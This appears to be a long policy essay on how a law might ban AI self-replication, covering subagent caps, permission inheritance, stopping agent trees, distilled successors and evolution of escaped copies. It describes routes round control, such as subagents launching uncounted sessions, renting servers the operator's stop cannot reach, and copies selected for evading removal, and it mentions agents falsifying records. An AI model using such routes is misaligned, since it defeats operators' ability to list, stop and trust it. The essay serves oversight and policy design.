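The step-by-step version is useless in practice because it bans the subagent team as well as the escaped copy. The renewal version distinguishes between them much better, but a ban would still need the authorization test to cover someone who releases an agent and is willing to keep renewing it.

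Renewal works best for the forgotten agent. The control test also bans it, but the agent keeps running until somebody finds it, whereas a missed renewal stops it automatically. The shop owner's agent would have stopped placing orders at its first missed renewal, probably within three months of the sale. If the owner had started it without an end date, that would be the offence, and a small fine would be enough if the agent had done nothing worse than buy too much stock.

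## How should limits apply to agents that launch other agents?

An end date limits how long an agent runs, but not how many other agents it starts. An agent that launches ten subagents, each of which launches ten more, has 110 agents below it, all covered by the same unexpired permission. Legislators could limit this growth by capping fan-out, the number of subagents one agent may launch, and delegation depth, the number of levels of launching allowed. At a depth of 1, the lead agent can launch subagents, but they can't launch any themselves.

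Any limit on agents that launch other agents would affect a lot of ordinary software. In March 2026, Willison (2026) listed seven programming tools that support subagents, including products from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral.

### What a subagent receives and how it ends

Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* describes how one agent launches another in Claude Code. The lead agent writes a task description and passes it to a launching tool, and the harness opens a new session. The subagent starts with its own instructions, the task description, and usually the project's standing rules. It can't see the lead agent's conversation or the files the lead agent has read. It works with its own set of tools, often while the lead agent does something else, and sends back a summary.

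Using subagents keeps long logs and search results out of the lead agent's context. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* recommends them for tasks that involve exploring at least ten files or doing at least three independent pieces of work.

Claude Code also has a kind of subagent called a fork, which inherits the whole conversation along with the lead agent's model, instructions and tools. A fork is about as exact a copy as a running session can have, and by default Claude can start one without being asked. Anthropic already prevents forks from starting other forks, though they can launch ordinary subagents.

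Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, seems to work differently. A user's post on OpenAI's forum, *Sub Agents are Fully Hydrating Parents Context*, reports that Codex's subagents receive the lead agent's full history by default. A replication ban that exempted subagents for being only partial copies might exempt most of Claude Code's but few of Codex's.

A subagent normally stops when it returns its result, but it can often be resumed. Claude Code, for example, keeps a subagent's record for 30 days by default, and the lead agent can resume most kinds of subagent, with their full history, by sending a message. A law based on the number of running agents therefore needs to specify whether a resumed subagent counts as a new one.

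### What large teams cost and achieve

Some jobs need far more agents than one conversation can coordinate. For these, Claude can write a script, called a dynamic workflow, that launches the agents and collects their results. Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows* describes runs of dozens to hundreds of agents and suggests uses such as converting 500 files to a new format.

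The best-known example is Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, used dynamic workflows to port it from one programming language to another. According to All Things How, this produced roughly 750,000 lines of code in 11 days, and 99.8% of the existing test suite still passed. That is far more code than one programmer could write in that time.

Teams like this are expensive. Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* warns that they use meaningfully more of a customer's allowance than a typical session, and Claude Code displays a warning when a workflow schedules more than 25 agents or is on course to use more than 1.5 million tokens. Qu and colleagues report that an agent on a cheap open-weight model costs $1 an hour, and at that rate 100 agents would cost $800 for an eight-hour day.

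Adding agents doesn't always help. OpenAI's *Multi-agent*, a guide for developers building on its models, recommends a single agent when each step depends on the one before or when several agents would compete to change the same thing.

### Why a cap on one number does little

Suppose every agent launches b subagents, down to a depth of d. There is one lead agent, with b agents on the level below it, b² on the next, and so on. The total is

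N = 1 + b + b² + … + b^d = (b^(d+1) − 1) / (b − 1)

The short form comes from multiplying the sum by b and subtracting the original sum. Every term except b^(d+1) and 1 cancels, leaving N(b − 1) = b^(d+1) − 1.

| Subagents per agent | Total at depth 1 | Total at depth 3 | Total at depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 40 | 1,093 |
| 5 | 6 | 156 | 19,531 |
| 10 | 11 | 1,111 | 1,111,111 |
| 20 | 21 | 8,421 | 67,368,421 |

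A limit of three subagents per agent still allows more than a thousand agents in total by depth 6. A depth limit of 1 doesn't cap the total either, because a lead agent could launch a thousand subagents directly.

Limiting how many agents run at once doesn't limit the total either, since new agents can replace those that finish. If 20 subagents run at a time and each takes six minutes, the lead agent can launch 200 an hour, or 4,800 a day. In the extreme case, each agent starts one successor and then stops. The chain can continue forever, even though the fan-out is 1 and only one or two agents are running at any moment.

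A law would therefore have to cap the total number of agents or the total spending. With a spending cap, nobody has to decide what counts as an agent. *Codex CLI v0.142 Delegation Modes and Token Budgets* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a Codex setting that works this way. In its example, a lead agent's subagents share a budget of 100,000 tokens, and Codex aborts the work when they have used it up.

A step limit on agents that launch other agents works only if they all share one budget. In LibreChat, a free chat program that supports agents, an agent can take 50 steps by default. LibreChat's *Agents Endpoint Object Structure* explains that each subagent gets its own step budget, equal to that of the agent that runs it. A lead agent and its ten subagents could therefore take 550 steps in total, and a tree of 1,111 agents could take 55,550.

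### The limits that products set today

The table shows the documented defaults for several products. The numbers exclude the lead agent.

| Product | Subagents at once | Levels of subagents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, ordinary subagents | 20 per session | 3 | No limit |
| Claude Code, dynamic workflows | 16 per run, fewer on small machines | One script launches the agents | 1,000 per run |
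| Codex, May 2026 | 6 | 1 | None listed |
| Codex, September 2026 | Codex chooses, unless the user sets a number | None listed | None listed |
| OpenAI's multi-agent feature for developers | 3 across the whole tree | No fixed limit | No fixed limit |

When 20 subagents are already running in Claude Code, the next launch fails with an error that includes an instruction not to retry. At the depth limit, Claude Code withholds the launching tool from ordinary subagents, so they must do the work themselves. OpenClaw also removes the launching tools at its depth limit. It separately limits each agent to five active subagents, which would still allow a tree of 156 agents at depth 3.

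These limits change quickly. In May, OpenAI's *Subagents* advised most Codex users to keep the depth at 1, because at greater depths a broad instruction could lead agents to repeatedly launch more agents. By September, OpenAI no longer listed a depth setting for Codex. Dynamic workflows initially had a limit of 16 agents at once, but users can now raise it to 256.

The limits are also easy to exceed. A Claude Code user can change the limits on nesting depth and simultaneous subagents in a settings file, or turn on a mode called ultracode, which lifts the limit of 20 simultaneous subagents and hides the warning about large workflows. With ultracode on, one request can start several workflows in a row, each allowed 1,000 agents. Even without it, more than 20 subagents can run at once, because resuming a finished subagent doesn't count as a launch.

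The companies mostly use these limits to control costs, keep computers responsive and stop faulty scripts, so none of this is negligent. But a legislator who copied the numbers into a replication ban would be using them for a purpose they weren't meant for.

### No more permission than the parent

A rule that no subagent may have more permissions than the agent that launched it would limit what agents can do, which a cap on their number does not. If the lead agent can read files but not delete them, its subagents can't delete them either, nor can any agents they launch. An inspector who knew that the software enforced this rule would only have to check the lead agent's permissions, even in a tree of 1,111 agents.

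Codex comes close to this rule. Its subagents inherit the lead agent's sandbox, which restricts what an agent can do on the computer, and the user's current choices override any looser settings in a subagent's own file. But inheritance can give a subagent more access than it needs. OpenAI's *multi agent* describes another of the company's services, in which subagents inherit the configured outside tools and the credentials for them. A subagent that only has to summarize a document could therefore use all of those tools.

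Claude Code allows some exceptions. A user can connect a subagent to an outside service that the lead agent can't use, such as a browser for testing web pages. The user can also let a subagent edit files without asking, even if the lead agent has to ask first. A subagent can't skip permission checks altogether unless the lead agent also skips them.

Giving the browser only to the subagent that needs it is safer than giving it to the whole team, so it would be a mistake to forbid this, as a strict version of the rule would. It makes more sense to compare each subagent's permissions with what the operator has granted to the whole team. The lead agent must not be able to add to that grant. Claude can write the file that defines a new subagent, and Claude Code starts using the file within seconds, so a person should have to approve any definition that adds permissions.

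When a permission involves an amount, an agent and its subagents should draw on one shared pool. If a lead agent may spend $100 and each of its 20 subagents gets the same permission, the subagents can spend $2,000 between them. Permission to read a folder doesn't have this problem, because giving it to all 20 exposes no more files. Launches should also come from a shared pool, so an agent with 1,000 launches left should have to give its subagents part of that number instead of a new 1,000 each.

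Permission can also spread from a subagent to the rest of the team. When a background subagent in Claude Code asks for permission, the user can grant it for the whole session, and that grant also covers the lead agent. Users who approve almost everything might not notice the wider scope.

### Stopping the whole tree

A third rule is that stopping an agent must also stop all its descendants, meaning the agents it launched, the agents those launched, and so on. Computers don't generally do this automatically, so the harness has to record which agent launched which, block new launches and then end every descendant. If it started ending agents before blocking launches, one that was still running might start a replacement in a part of the tree the harness had already cleared.

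Claude Code's workflows handle stopping fairly well. After a user stops a run, the run stays on the screen until all its agents' processes have ended, and a second stop command signals any that remain. Claude Code also blocks relaunching the workflow until they have all ended, so two copies of the same team can't run at once. A legal duty to stop a tree of agents could use the same standard and count the stop as complete only when the last process has ended.

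Other controls over running agents also have gaps. In some automated uses of Claude Code, a subagent can outlast the agent that launched it and report to the main conversation instead. This is acceptable as long as stopping the main session also stops the subagent. If a company switches workflows off, runs already in progress continue. ChatGPT's web version shows users what its subagents are doing but has no button to stop an individual subagent.

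Claude Code lets a later message restart a subagent that Claude stopped, but if the user stopped it, only the user can resume it. A replication ban should require that only a person can restart an agent that a person has stopped, because otherwise another agent could undo the shutdown.

To stop only the misbehaving agents in a team, an operator needs to know what each agent is doing. In *Encrypted Subagent Delegation*, Vaughan (July 2026) reported that newer versions of Codex encrypt the tasks that lead agents send to subagents on some models, so the operator has no readable record of them. Vaughan suggests storing a separate readable copy for audits, which a modified version of Codex already does. Under a ban, an operator would need a record like this to show what a subagent had permission to do.

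### Caps as a legal line

A legal cap on the number of agents a system may launch is easy to enforce, because the harness can easily count them and a prosecutor could prove a violation from the logs. A cap also limits the damage from mistakes, such as a faulty script that keeps launching agents until someone notices.

However, the number of agents is a much better guide to cost than to danger. If each agent costs $1 an hour, five hundred agents that can only read files and look for missing tests would cost $500 an hour, but they can't do much harm. A single agent with the administrator's password to a cloud account could put copies of itself where the operator would never look.

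A low cap would also burden some of the most useful teams. With a limit of 20 agents in total, Sumner would probably have needed much longer to port Bun. Operators could respond by giving each agent a longer list of files, which would reduce the count without reducing what the agents could do. A cap of 1,000 would spare nearly all useful teams but would do little except catch runaway scripts.

The most serious problem is that a cap applies only to launches that somebody counts. Claude Code removes the launching tool from subagents at the depth limit, but many of them still have a command line. Unless its permissions forbid this, such a subagent could start a separate Claude Code session with its own limit of 20. An agent could also hire another company's service, which might run hundreds of agents without the operator's knowledge, or start an independent program on another machine. People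 drafting a replication ban should worry more about these launches than about the ones the harness counts.

Depth limits also don't cover agents that people launch directly. In the July 2026 incident, OpenAI's researchers had launched tens of thousands of agents, so a depth limit wouldn't have restricted those agents.

The law could require operators to limit the total size and spending of each team of agents, instead of fixing a number itself. Operators would enforce these limits with software that the agents can't change. Everything an agent starts would count toward the limits, however the agent starts it. A spending limit would restrict the use of many outside services, since most of them charge. It wouldn't stop an agent from running copies on stolen machines, which is one reason to keep the separate ban on using stolen resources.

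### The nine cases

The cap in the table allows each lead agent 20 subagents at a time. Under the tree rule, everything an agent starts must stay within the permissions and spending limit the operator set, and must stop when the operator stops the lead agent.

| Case | What the agent launches | Cap of 20 | Tree rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoscaler | Nothing, since ordinary software adds the copies | Allowed | Allowed |
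| Backup | Nothing | Allowed | Allowed |
| Subagent team | 19 subagents, if the lead agent is one of the 20 members | Allowed | Allowed |
| Download | Nothing, since a person makes the copy | Allowed | Allowed |
| Rented server | One model on an outside machine | Allowed | Allowed only if the operator's stop reaches the server |
| Forgotten agent | Only its own next session | Allowed | Allowed, since it adds no other agents |
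| Trained successor | One new model | Allowed | Allowed if it stays within the operator's limits and stops with the agent |
| Deliberate release | As many copies as it can | Banned above 20 | Banned, unless a person can still stop every copy |
| Escaped copy | One copy | Allowed | Banned |

The cap gives the wrong answer for the escaped copy, which is only one copy and therefore within any limit a legislature might choose.

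The subagent team should be legal, and a cap of 20 barely allows it. If the legislature had instead copied OpenAI's default of three subagents at a time, the operator would have to run the same harmless team in batches. The tree rule allows the team because its members use the operator's account, have no permissions beyond those the operator granted, and stop together.

The rented server passes any cap because it adds only one model. Under the tree rule, whether the rental is allowed depends on how the agent sets it up. If the operator stops the lead agent, the model on the server may keep running and the cloud company will keep charging for it, because nothing connects the server to the agent's session. To comply, the agent would have to rent the server through an account that the operator's stop command also covers, or report the server and hand over a way to switch it off, as the control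 test requires. If it does neither, the rental should be illegal, even if it costs $5 and the operator approved a budget of $500.

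## Does training or distilling a successor count as replication?

An agent can install another developer's model on a rented server, or it can build its own. In the trained-successor case, the agent trains a small model on its own outputs and puts it to work. The new model has different weights, so a ban on copying weights wouldn't apply, even if customers couldn't tell it from the original. Whether it should count as a copy depends on how much of the original carries over, which varies widely with the training method.

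### How a system can continue without its weights

The most direct method is distillation, in which a developer trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. A developer who has the teacher's weights can train the student on the probability the teacher gives to every possible next token. At each point in a text, the gap between the two models is

D = Σ p_T × ln(p_T / p_S)

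where p_T is the teacher's probability for a token, p_S is the student's, and the sum runs over all tokens. Suppose the teacher gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and "no" 0.1, while the student gives them 0.6 and 0.4. Then D = 0.9 × ln 1.5 + 0.1 × ln 0.25, or about 0.23. Training reduces D, which reaches zero only when the two models give the same probabilities.

An outsider who pays for a model's answers usually sees only the word it chose, such as "yes", and learns much less than from the probabilities it gave to each possible word. The outsider can still fine-tune an existing model on the written answers, and an agent that has saved its own answers can do the same. At an assumed price of $25 per million tokens, 10,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each would cost $250.

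An agent could also design a successor from scratch by choosing the data, writing the training program and deciding which behavior to reward. Or it could skip training and give its instructions and memory files to a different model.

| Method | What carries over | What is lost | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on the teacher's probabilities | Much of the teacher's behaviour, including some that nobody meant to pass on | Whatever the student is too small to learn | GPU time, and access to the teacher's weights |
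| Fine-tuning on written answers | Style, and skill at tasks like those in the answers | Rare behaviour and some safeguards | Hundreds of dollars for a narrow job, millions for a broad one |
| Designing and training a new model | What the agent builds into the data and rewards | Everything else | Thousands to many millions of dollars |
| Moving instructions and memory | Goals, facts, passwords and tone | The old model's abilities and unwritten habits | Cents |

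### What a student keeps

*Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) argues that a student model can match its teacher's score on the main test and still lose other abilities that made the teacher reliable. It therefore calls distillation a "lossy projection" of the teacher's behaviour and disputes the assumption, which developers often make, that a student with the teacher's score also has its abilities.

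*Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026) found that distilled student models reproduced their teachers' long chains of reasoning without learning when a problem called for one. The correlation between the models' reasoning and human thinking fell from 0.53 before distillation to 0.34 after it. The students also used about 2.4 times as many tokens per correct answer.

Rare behaviour is especially easy to lose. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) trained teachers to refuse requests that contained a secret trigger, which they did almost perfectly. Students trained on the teachers' written answers picked up little of this behaviour, but students trained on the teachers' probabilities could pick up much more. An agent that fine-tunes a successor on its ordinary work would therefore probably pass on its common behaviour but lose its rare behaviour.

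Distillation has mixed effects on safety. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compared distilled models with ordinary instruction-tuned ones. On harmless prompts, toxic output rose from 17.7% to 20.3% and stereotyping from 4.9% to 10.5%, but in one privacy attack the leak rate fell from 96.5% to 49.7%. A regulator therefore can't assume that a safe agent's successor is safe, or that one that behaves less safely isn't a copy.

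### The campaigns to distill Claude

The largest known distillation efforts are alleged attempts by companies to imitate a competitor. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

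The alleged scale has since grown. In June, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic had told US senators about nearly 29 million exchanges by Alibaba's Qwen laboratory. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) put Alibaba's total between May and July at over 151 million. Alibaba's software added a fixed prompt that made Claude write out its reasoning. Anthropic says Alibaba used the transcripts to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. At 1,000 tokens per exchange and the same assumed price, the 151 million answers would have cost about $3.8 million.

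Three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), made similar accusations against six Chinese companies in a joint advisory that September. The agencies call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. But they list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, although OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until that August, months after R1 came out.

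The accused companies DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai didn't immediately respond to a request for comment on the agencies' claims, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). China's commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use, according to Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026) in the state-owned Global Times.

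Moonshot responded in July to claims about its Kimi K3 model. Huang Zhenxin, who runs its enterprise business, said that K3's gains came from original changes to its architecture and not from copying existing models (林, 2026, *新模型爆火，月之暗面首次回应模型蒸馏、暂停新客订阅等质疑*). *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes a Moonshot employee who joked that the company must have trained K3 in the 15 days after Fable 5 "went public on July 1". The joke is a weak defence, because customers had already used Fable 5 before the government's order of 12 June, and a developer can add distilled data late in training.

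Anthropic's evidence, such as account data that matched the profiles of Moonshot's senior staff, is mainly about who asked the questions. It is much harder to show how much of a model's ability came from the answers. Even Dean Ball of OpenAI, who attacked K3 for other reasons, thought distillation couldn't account for its performance.

For a replication ban, it matters more that people decided to train these students. Claude answered questions but had no part in the plan. If the accusations are true, the companies broke Anthropic's terms of service, but Claude didn't replicate itself. The case would be different if an agent decided on its own to collect its answers and train a student on them.

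### Traits that pass through numbers

Distillation can also pass on traits that nobody can see in the training data. Cloud and colleagues named this subliminal learning in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. Researchers tell a teacher model that it loves an animal, such as cats.
2. The teacher continues lists of three-digit numbers.
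3. A filter removes every answer that contains anything besides numbers and separators.
4. The student trains on the remaining numbers without seeing the instruction about cats.
5. The researchers ask the student for its favourite animal, and it sometimes names cats far more often than before.

Cloud and colleagues found that this worked reliably only when both models started from the same trained weights. They proposed a mathematical explanation in which a small training step that brings the student's outputs closer to the teacher's on any subject also tends to move the student's weights toward the teacher's, if the two models started from the same weights. The student can therefore become more like the teacher on other subjects too.

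Later studies disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues saw it disappear when they trained all of a student's weights instead of using LoRA, which saves compute by training only a small set of added weights. The effect also depended heavily on context. In one setup, a student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the test began with the same standard instructions as its training, but in only 12.9% without them. The original model's rate was 8.9%.

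*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) did find the effect after training all the weights of a small model, as well as some transfer between models that didn't share a base. The table shows how often a student named the target animal more than every comparison student did, and the typical size of the effect in those runs.

| Relationship between teacher and student | Share of runs above every comparison | Median increase in those runs |
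|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

By contrast, *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer in either direction between two larger models, OLMo and Qwen. The two results are compatible, since an effect this weak could easily fail to appear in a small number of runs. Either way, a shared base model matters a great deal for transfer, and an agent that runs on an open-weight model can easily give its successor the same base.

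These experiments suggest that an inspector may not be able to recognize a successor by reading its training data, because the data would contain only numbers. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) followed chains in which each student taught the next, and found that once a trait had reached the first student, it decayed only slowly in later rounds of training.

But these studies are weak evidence that an AI system's aims survive distillation. A student may pick up a related trait instead of the teacher's own, as *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) shows with favourite colours. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) notes that such studies can't show whether the student has acquired the teacher's preference or only the concept, so a student that says "owl" more often may not be willing to act for the benefit of owls.

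A successor would probably be trained on real work rather than lists of numbers. *Imprinting* (2026) finds that a teacher's dispositions can pass to students built on different base models through answers to everyday tasks. A more capable successor might therefore pick up its predecessor's habits along with its skills, whether or not anyone intended it.

### Moving the notes and the persona

People have also carried AI personas from one model to another. After OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, some users pasted saved instructions and old conversations into other companies' models to try to rebuild companions they had grown attached to. Some felt that the same character had returned. Their impression is weak evidence that anything besides text had moved, since most chat models will imitate a warm or playful style if someone describes it.

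The stronger evidence is about tasks continuing from one model to another. The OpenAI agents that picked up their predecessors' work in July ran on a different model and needed no training or copied weights.

For many jobs, an agent's notes matter more than its model's weights. If an agent that manages hotel bookings loses its notes, it no longer knows which guests are due on Friday. Guests may not notice any change, however, if the hotel keeps the notes and switches to another company's model. But a very weak model couldn't do the work however many notes it had, so a test of replication has to consider the whole agent, including its model, memory and tools.

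### Four ways to define a functional copy

A legislator who wants to cover copies with different weights could define them by ability, behaviour, goals or descent. Suppose an agent handles claims for an insurance company, and three other systems might count as its copies:

- The next model: the developer's engineers train a better general model, and use the current one to clean the data and grade practice answers.
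- The small student: the agent fine-tunes a small model on 10,000 of its own decisions. The student makes the same decision on 96% of claims but can't do much else.
- The outside model: the agent installs another company's model, which is just as capable, and hands over its notes and instructions.

| Definition of a copy | Next model | Small student | Outside model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same weights | No | No | No |
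| Similar or greater ability | Yes | No | Yes, if installing a model counts as creating a system |
| Similar behaviour | Unclear | Yes, on claims | Perhaps, with the same notes |
| Same goals | Only if the developer trains them in | Probably, for this job | Yes, if it follows the notes |
| Descent from the agent | Yes | Yes | No |

The ability test in the IDAIS wording covers almost every new model that developers build with AI help, because they usually want each one to be at least as good as the last. Human approval and assistance can make this legal, but then legality depends only on the permission, not on the comparison of abilities. Both the ability test and a weights-only test miss the small student, which is the most faithful imitation of the three.

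An ability test also misses weak systems that can spread. The small model in Anthropic's October study could install another model on unfamiliar hardware, though a leading model could easily outperform it at most other things. The law would also have to specify which predecessor to compare each successor with. If each successor scored 90% as high as its parent, every one would be "similar" to its parent, but the seventh would score only 48% as high as the original.

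Comparing behaviour seems more promising, but simply counting matching answers is misleading because accurate models will often agree even if they are unrelated. Suppose two unrelated models each answer 95% of a set of four-option questions correctly, and their mistakes are independent. Both will be right on 90.25% of the questions (0.95 × 0.95), and they will occasionally choose the same wrong answer, so they will agree on about 90.3%. A law that treated 90% agreement as proof of copying would therefore cover unrelated models this accurate. An investigator should compare unusual mistakes instead, although models that learned from the same websites will share some of those too.

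Shared goals come closest to what people fear, a system that keeps pursuing an aim after its operator has stopped it. An investigator can compare the two systems' notes files if the goal is written there, but nobody can reliably read a goal that came from training in a model's weights, and the model's answers about its own goals could be wrong.

Investigators can more easily establish that one model descends from another if the operator has kept records. Without records, they might use a method like the one in *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025), which traces parts of a distilled model's output back to its teacher. A developer can also put a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern, into a model's answers. *Imprinting* notes that watermarks can leave traces in a student model, but that paraphrasing the answers weakens those traces.

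Defining replication as descent would cover far too much. Anthropic says that Alibaba trained on Claude's answers and also used Claude to help develop training environments and model architectures. By this account, Qwen descends from Claude in two ways, and the Qwen model that Claude installed in Palisade's tests might have been related to it. But the estimated 151 billion tokens of answers would be a small part of the trillions that a large model is usually trained on. Many models have also been trained on web pages written by other models, so if any amount of descent is enough, most new models count as copies of several competitors.

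### Intent and control

Legislators could narrow the test to cover only successors that a system made in order to continue itself. This would exempt an agent that trains a cheaper model to save its operator money. But that agent might write the same training program as one trying to outlast a shutdown. Its stated reasons would be some evidence of its purpose, but they may not be reliable, because OpenAI's agents falsified records in July and models sometimes role-play.

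The basic offence shouldn't require proof of an AI agent's intent. People's intent is more useful for setting penalties. Someone who tells an agent to train a successor that nobody can switch off should face a heavier penalty than an operator who forgot to restrict an outside account.

It is much easier to tell whether the successor is outside the operator's control. An inspector can check where it runs, whether it is on the operator's list and whether the stop command reaches it. This condition also excludes the developer's next model, which engineers train and release themselves, and the insurance agent's small student model, as long as it stays on the company's machines.

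The condition should also cover an agent that uploads its student's weights to a public website without running them. The operator version of the control test allows a person to publish weights, but here the agent's own action would put the successor beyond the operator's control. The law should therefore treat an agent's publication of a successor as deployment outside control, unless a person has specifically approved it.

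Under a workable definition, an AI system would replicate functionally when its own actions create or set up another system that can carry on a substantial part of its work or make further copies. The ban would apply if the operator couldn't list and stop that system. To decide what is substantial, an investigator could give the successor 200 of the original's recent tasks, along with its notes and tools, and see whether it completes at least half. The exact fraction is somewhat arbitrary, but the test measures the work that would continue, so a small student model that passes would count even if it lacks the original's unrelated abilities.

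### The nine cases

In the table, the ability version bans an AI system from bringing about any running system of similar or greater ability. The continuation version uses the definition above and applies only to successors outside the operator's control.

| Case | What continues | Ability version | Continuation version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoscaler | The same model | Unclear, since the scaling software may count as part of the system | Allowed |
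| Backup | Nothing is running | Allowed | Allowed |
| Subagent team | The same model, on parts of the task | Banned | Allowed |
| Download | The same model, through a person's choice | Allowed | Allowed |
| Rented server | Part of the work, on an open model | Depends on how good the open model is | Allowed if the operator can list and stop it |
| Forgotten agent | The same job, one session at a time | Unclear, since a restart may count as a new system | Allowed, if a restart doesn't count as a successor |
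| Trained successor | Part of the work, on new weights | Probably allowed, since the new model is small | Allowed if the operator can list and stop it |
| Deliberate release | The instruction to spread | Banned | Banned, unless the person can stop every copy |
| Escaped copy | The same model | Banned | Banned |

The ability version gives the wrong result in two cases. It bans the subagent team, which is harmless, and probably allows the trained successor wherever it runs, because a small model is unlikely to match its teacher's overall ability. Lowering the ability threshold would cover the successor, but also nearly any other model an agent might start.

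The trained successor should count as a functional replica if it can do a substantial part of the agent's work, but that alone shouldn't make it illegal. If it runs on the operator's machines, it is a cheaper way to do a job the operator already wanted done, and it needs only a place on the operator's list and a working off-switch. If the agent instead puts the new model on a server the operator can't reach, the law should treat it like the escaped copy, even if the two models share no weights.

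## Does danger begin when copies vary and are selected?

A trained successor always differs a little from the agent that made it. If it trains successors of its own, some will probably be better than others at finding machines or avoiding removal. These will leave more successors, which inherit whatever made them better. After many rounds, the whole population may be very hard to remove, although nobody designed it to be. Some researchers think AI systems become truly dangerous when they start to evolve in this way, and a ban could draw its line there. It would cover systems that reproduce with heritable variation (differences that copies pass on to their own copies) if some variants leave more copies than others.

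The biologist Richard Lewontin set out the conditions for natural selection. As *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) summarizes them, selection occurs wherever individuals differ, pass on their characteristics and spread at different rates. Biologists argue about the details but generally accept these conditions, according to *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026). None of the conditions requires living cells or intelligence.

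### How a small advantage takes over

Suppose that every escaped copy of an agent makes four new copies and then stops. People find and remove 55% of the new copies, so each ordinary copy leaves 1.8 successors on average. One variant happens to download its files more slowly, which makes it harder to notice. People find only 50% of its copies, so it leaves 2.0. If x is the variant's share of the population, its share one generation later is

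next x = 2.0x / (2.0x + 1.8(1 − x))

This divides the variant's successors by the successors of all copies. The ratio of variant copies to ordinary ones therefore grows by a factor of 2.0/1.8, or about 1.11, per generation. If the variant starts at 1%, that ratio is 1 to 99, and the two kinds are equally common after t generations, where

(2.0/1.8)^t = 99, so t = ln 99 / ln(2.0/1.8) ≈ 43.6

| Generation | Variant's share of the population |
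|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 10 | 2.8% |
| 20 | 7.7% |
| 30 | 19% |
| 44 | 51% |
| 60 | 85% |
| 88 | 99% |

Air and colleagues measured 30 to 60 minutes per copy, so 44 generations would take 22 to 44 hours at that rate. On the internet it would take much longer, because each copy would first have to find a suitable machine.

The variant can take over even while the population shrinks. Suppose machines become scarce and both figures fall by half, to 1.0 and 0.9. The variant still becomes the majority in the 44th generation, because its share depends only on the ratio between the two figures. By then, a population of 10,000 would have fallen to about 200. The people removing the copies might think they had nearly finished, but about half of the remaining copies would be the variant, whose numbers are not falling.

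Selection works only if inheritance is fairly accurate. If one in ten of the variant's successors loses the trait, the variant leaves on average only 1.8 successors that still have it, and it loses its advantage. If copying is perfect from the start, there are no variants to select from.

### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels warned in the journal PNAS that AI systems may soon evolve in this way. Their abstract, reprinted in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the standards and control which systems reproduce, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment and people lose control of it. They argue that ecosystems reliably produce cheating, parasitism and deception, even among very simple systems.

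One of its examples is Tierra, a sealed digital world in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Parasites that nobody had written evolved there. The programs were far simpler than a language model, so the danger doesn't depend on superintelligence. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a news release from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, makes the same point with the rabies virus, which manipulates mammals without any intelligence.

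Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also argue that imperfect control makes the problem worse, much as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. In the worked example, the slow downloader had an advantage only because people were searching for copies. The three authors therefore want AI reproduction to stay under "absolute and complete" central human control. They propose restricting replication, treating variants of a model as genetic material, and changing the selection pressures so that deception gives no advantage.

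Complete central control of open-weight models isn't possible, but the risk that copies will evolve resistance to removal is still a good reason to act early. Ten identical copies are much easier to remove than the descendants of the few that earlier searches missed.

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, had raised the same concern in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He argued that competition between AI developers already meets the three conditions for natural selection: AI agents differ, later versions keep features of earlier ones, and people adopt some more than others. But he also applied these conditions to languages, legal systems and car designs. A car design that sells well influences many later ones, and nobody worries that cars will escape their manufacturer's control as a result. The conditions describe a very common process, and most examples of it are harmless.

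### Is AI domesticated?

The philosopher Maarten Boudry replied to the three authors in PNAS in July, arguing that AI is domesticated and not yet a Darwinian threat. In an earlier article, *The Selfish Machine*, he and Simon Friederich had conceded that AI development meets the minimal definition of natural selection, but argued that what matters is who controls reproduction. They also accepted that superintelligent systems could gravely endanger human societies if they "go feral" and reproduce without supervision.

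Much of the dispute is about how close that is. Müller and colleagues consider the Darwin Gödel Machine a step towards an ecosystem. In this research system, an AI agent rewrites its own code, and the versions that do well can produce further versions. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, answers that this is still selective breeding, because people chose the programming tests that determine which versions do well.

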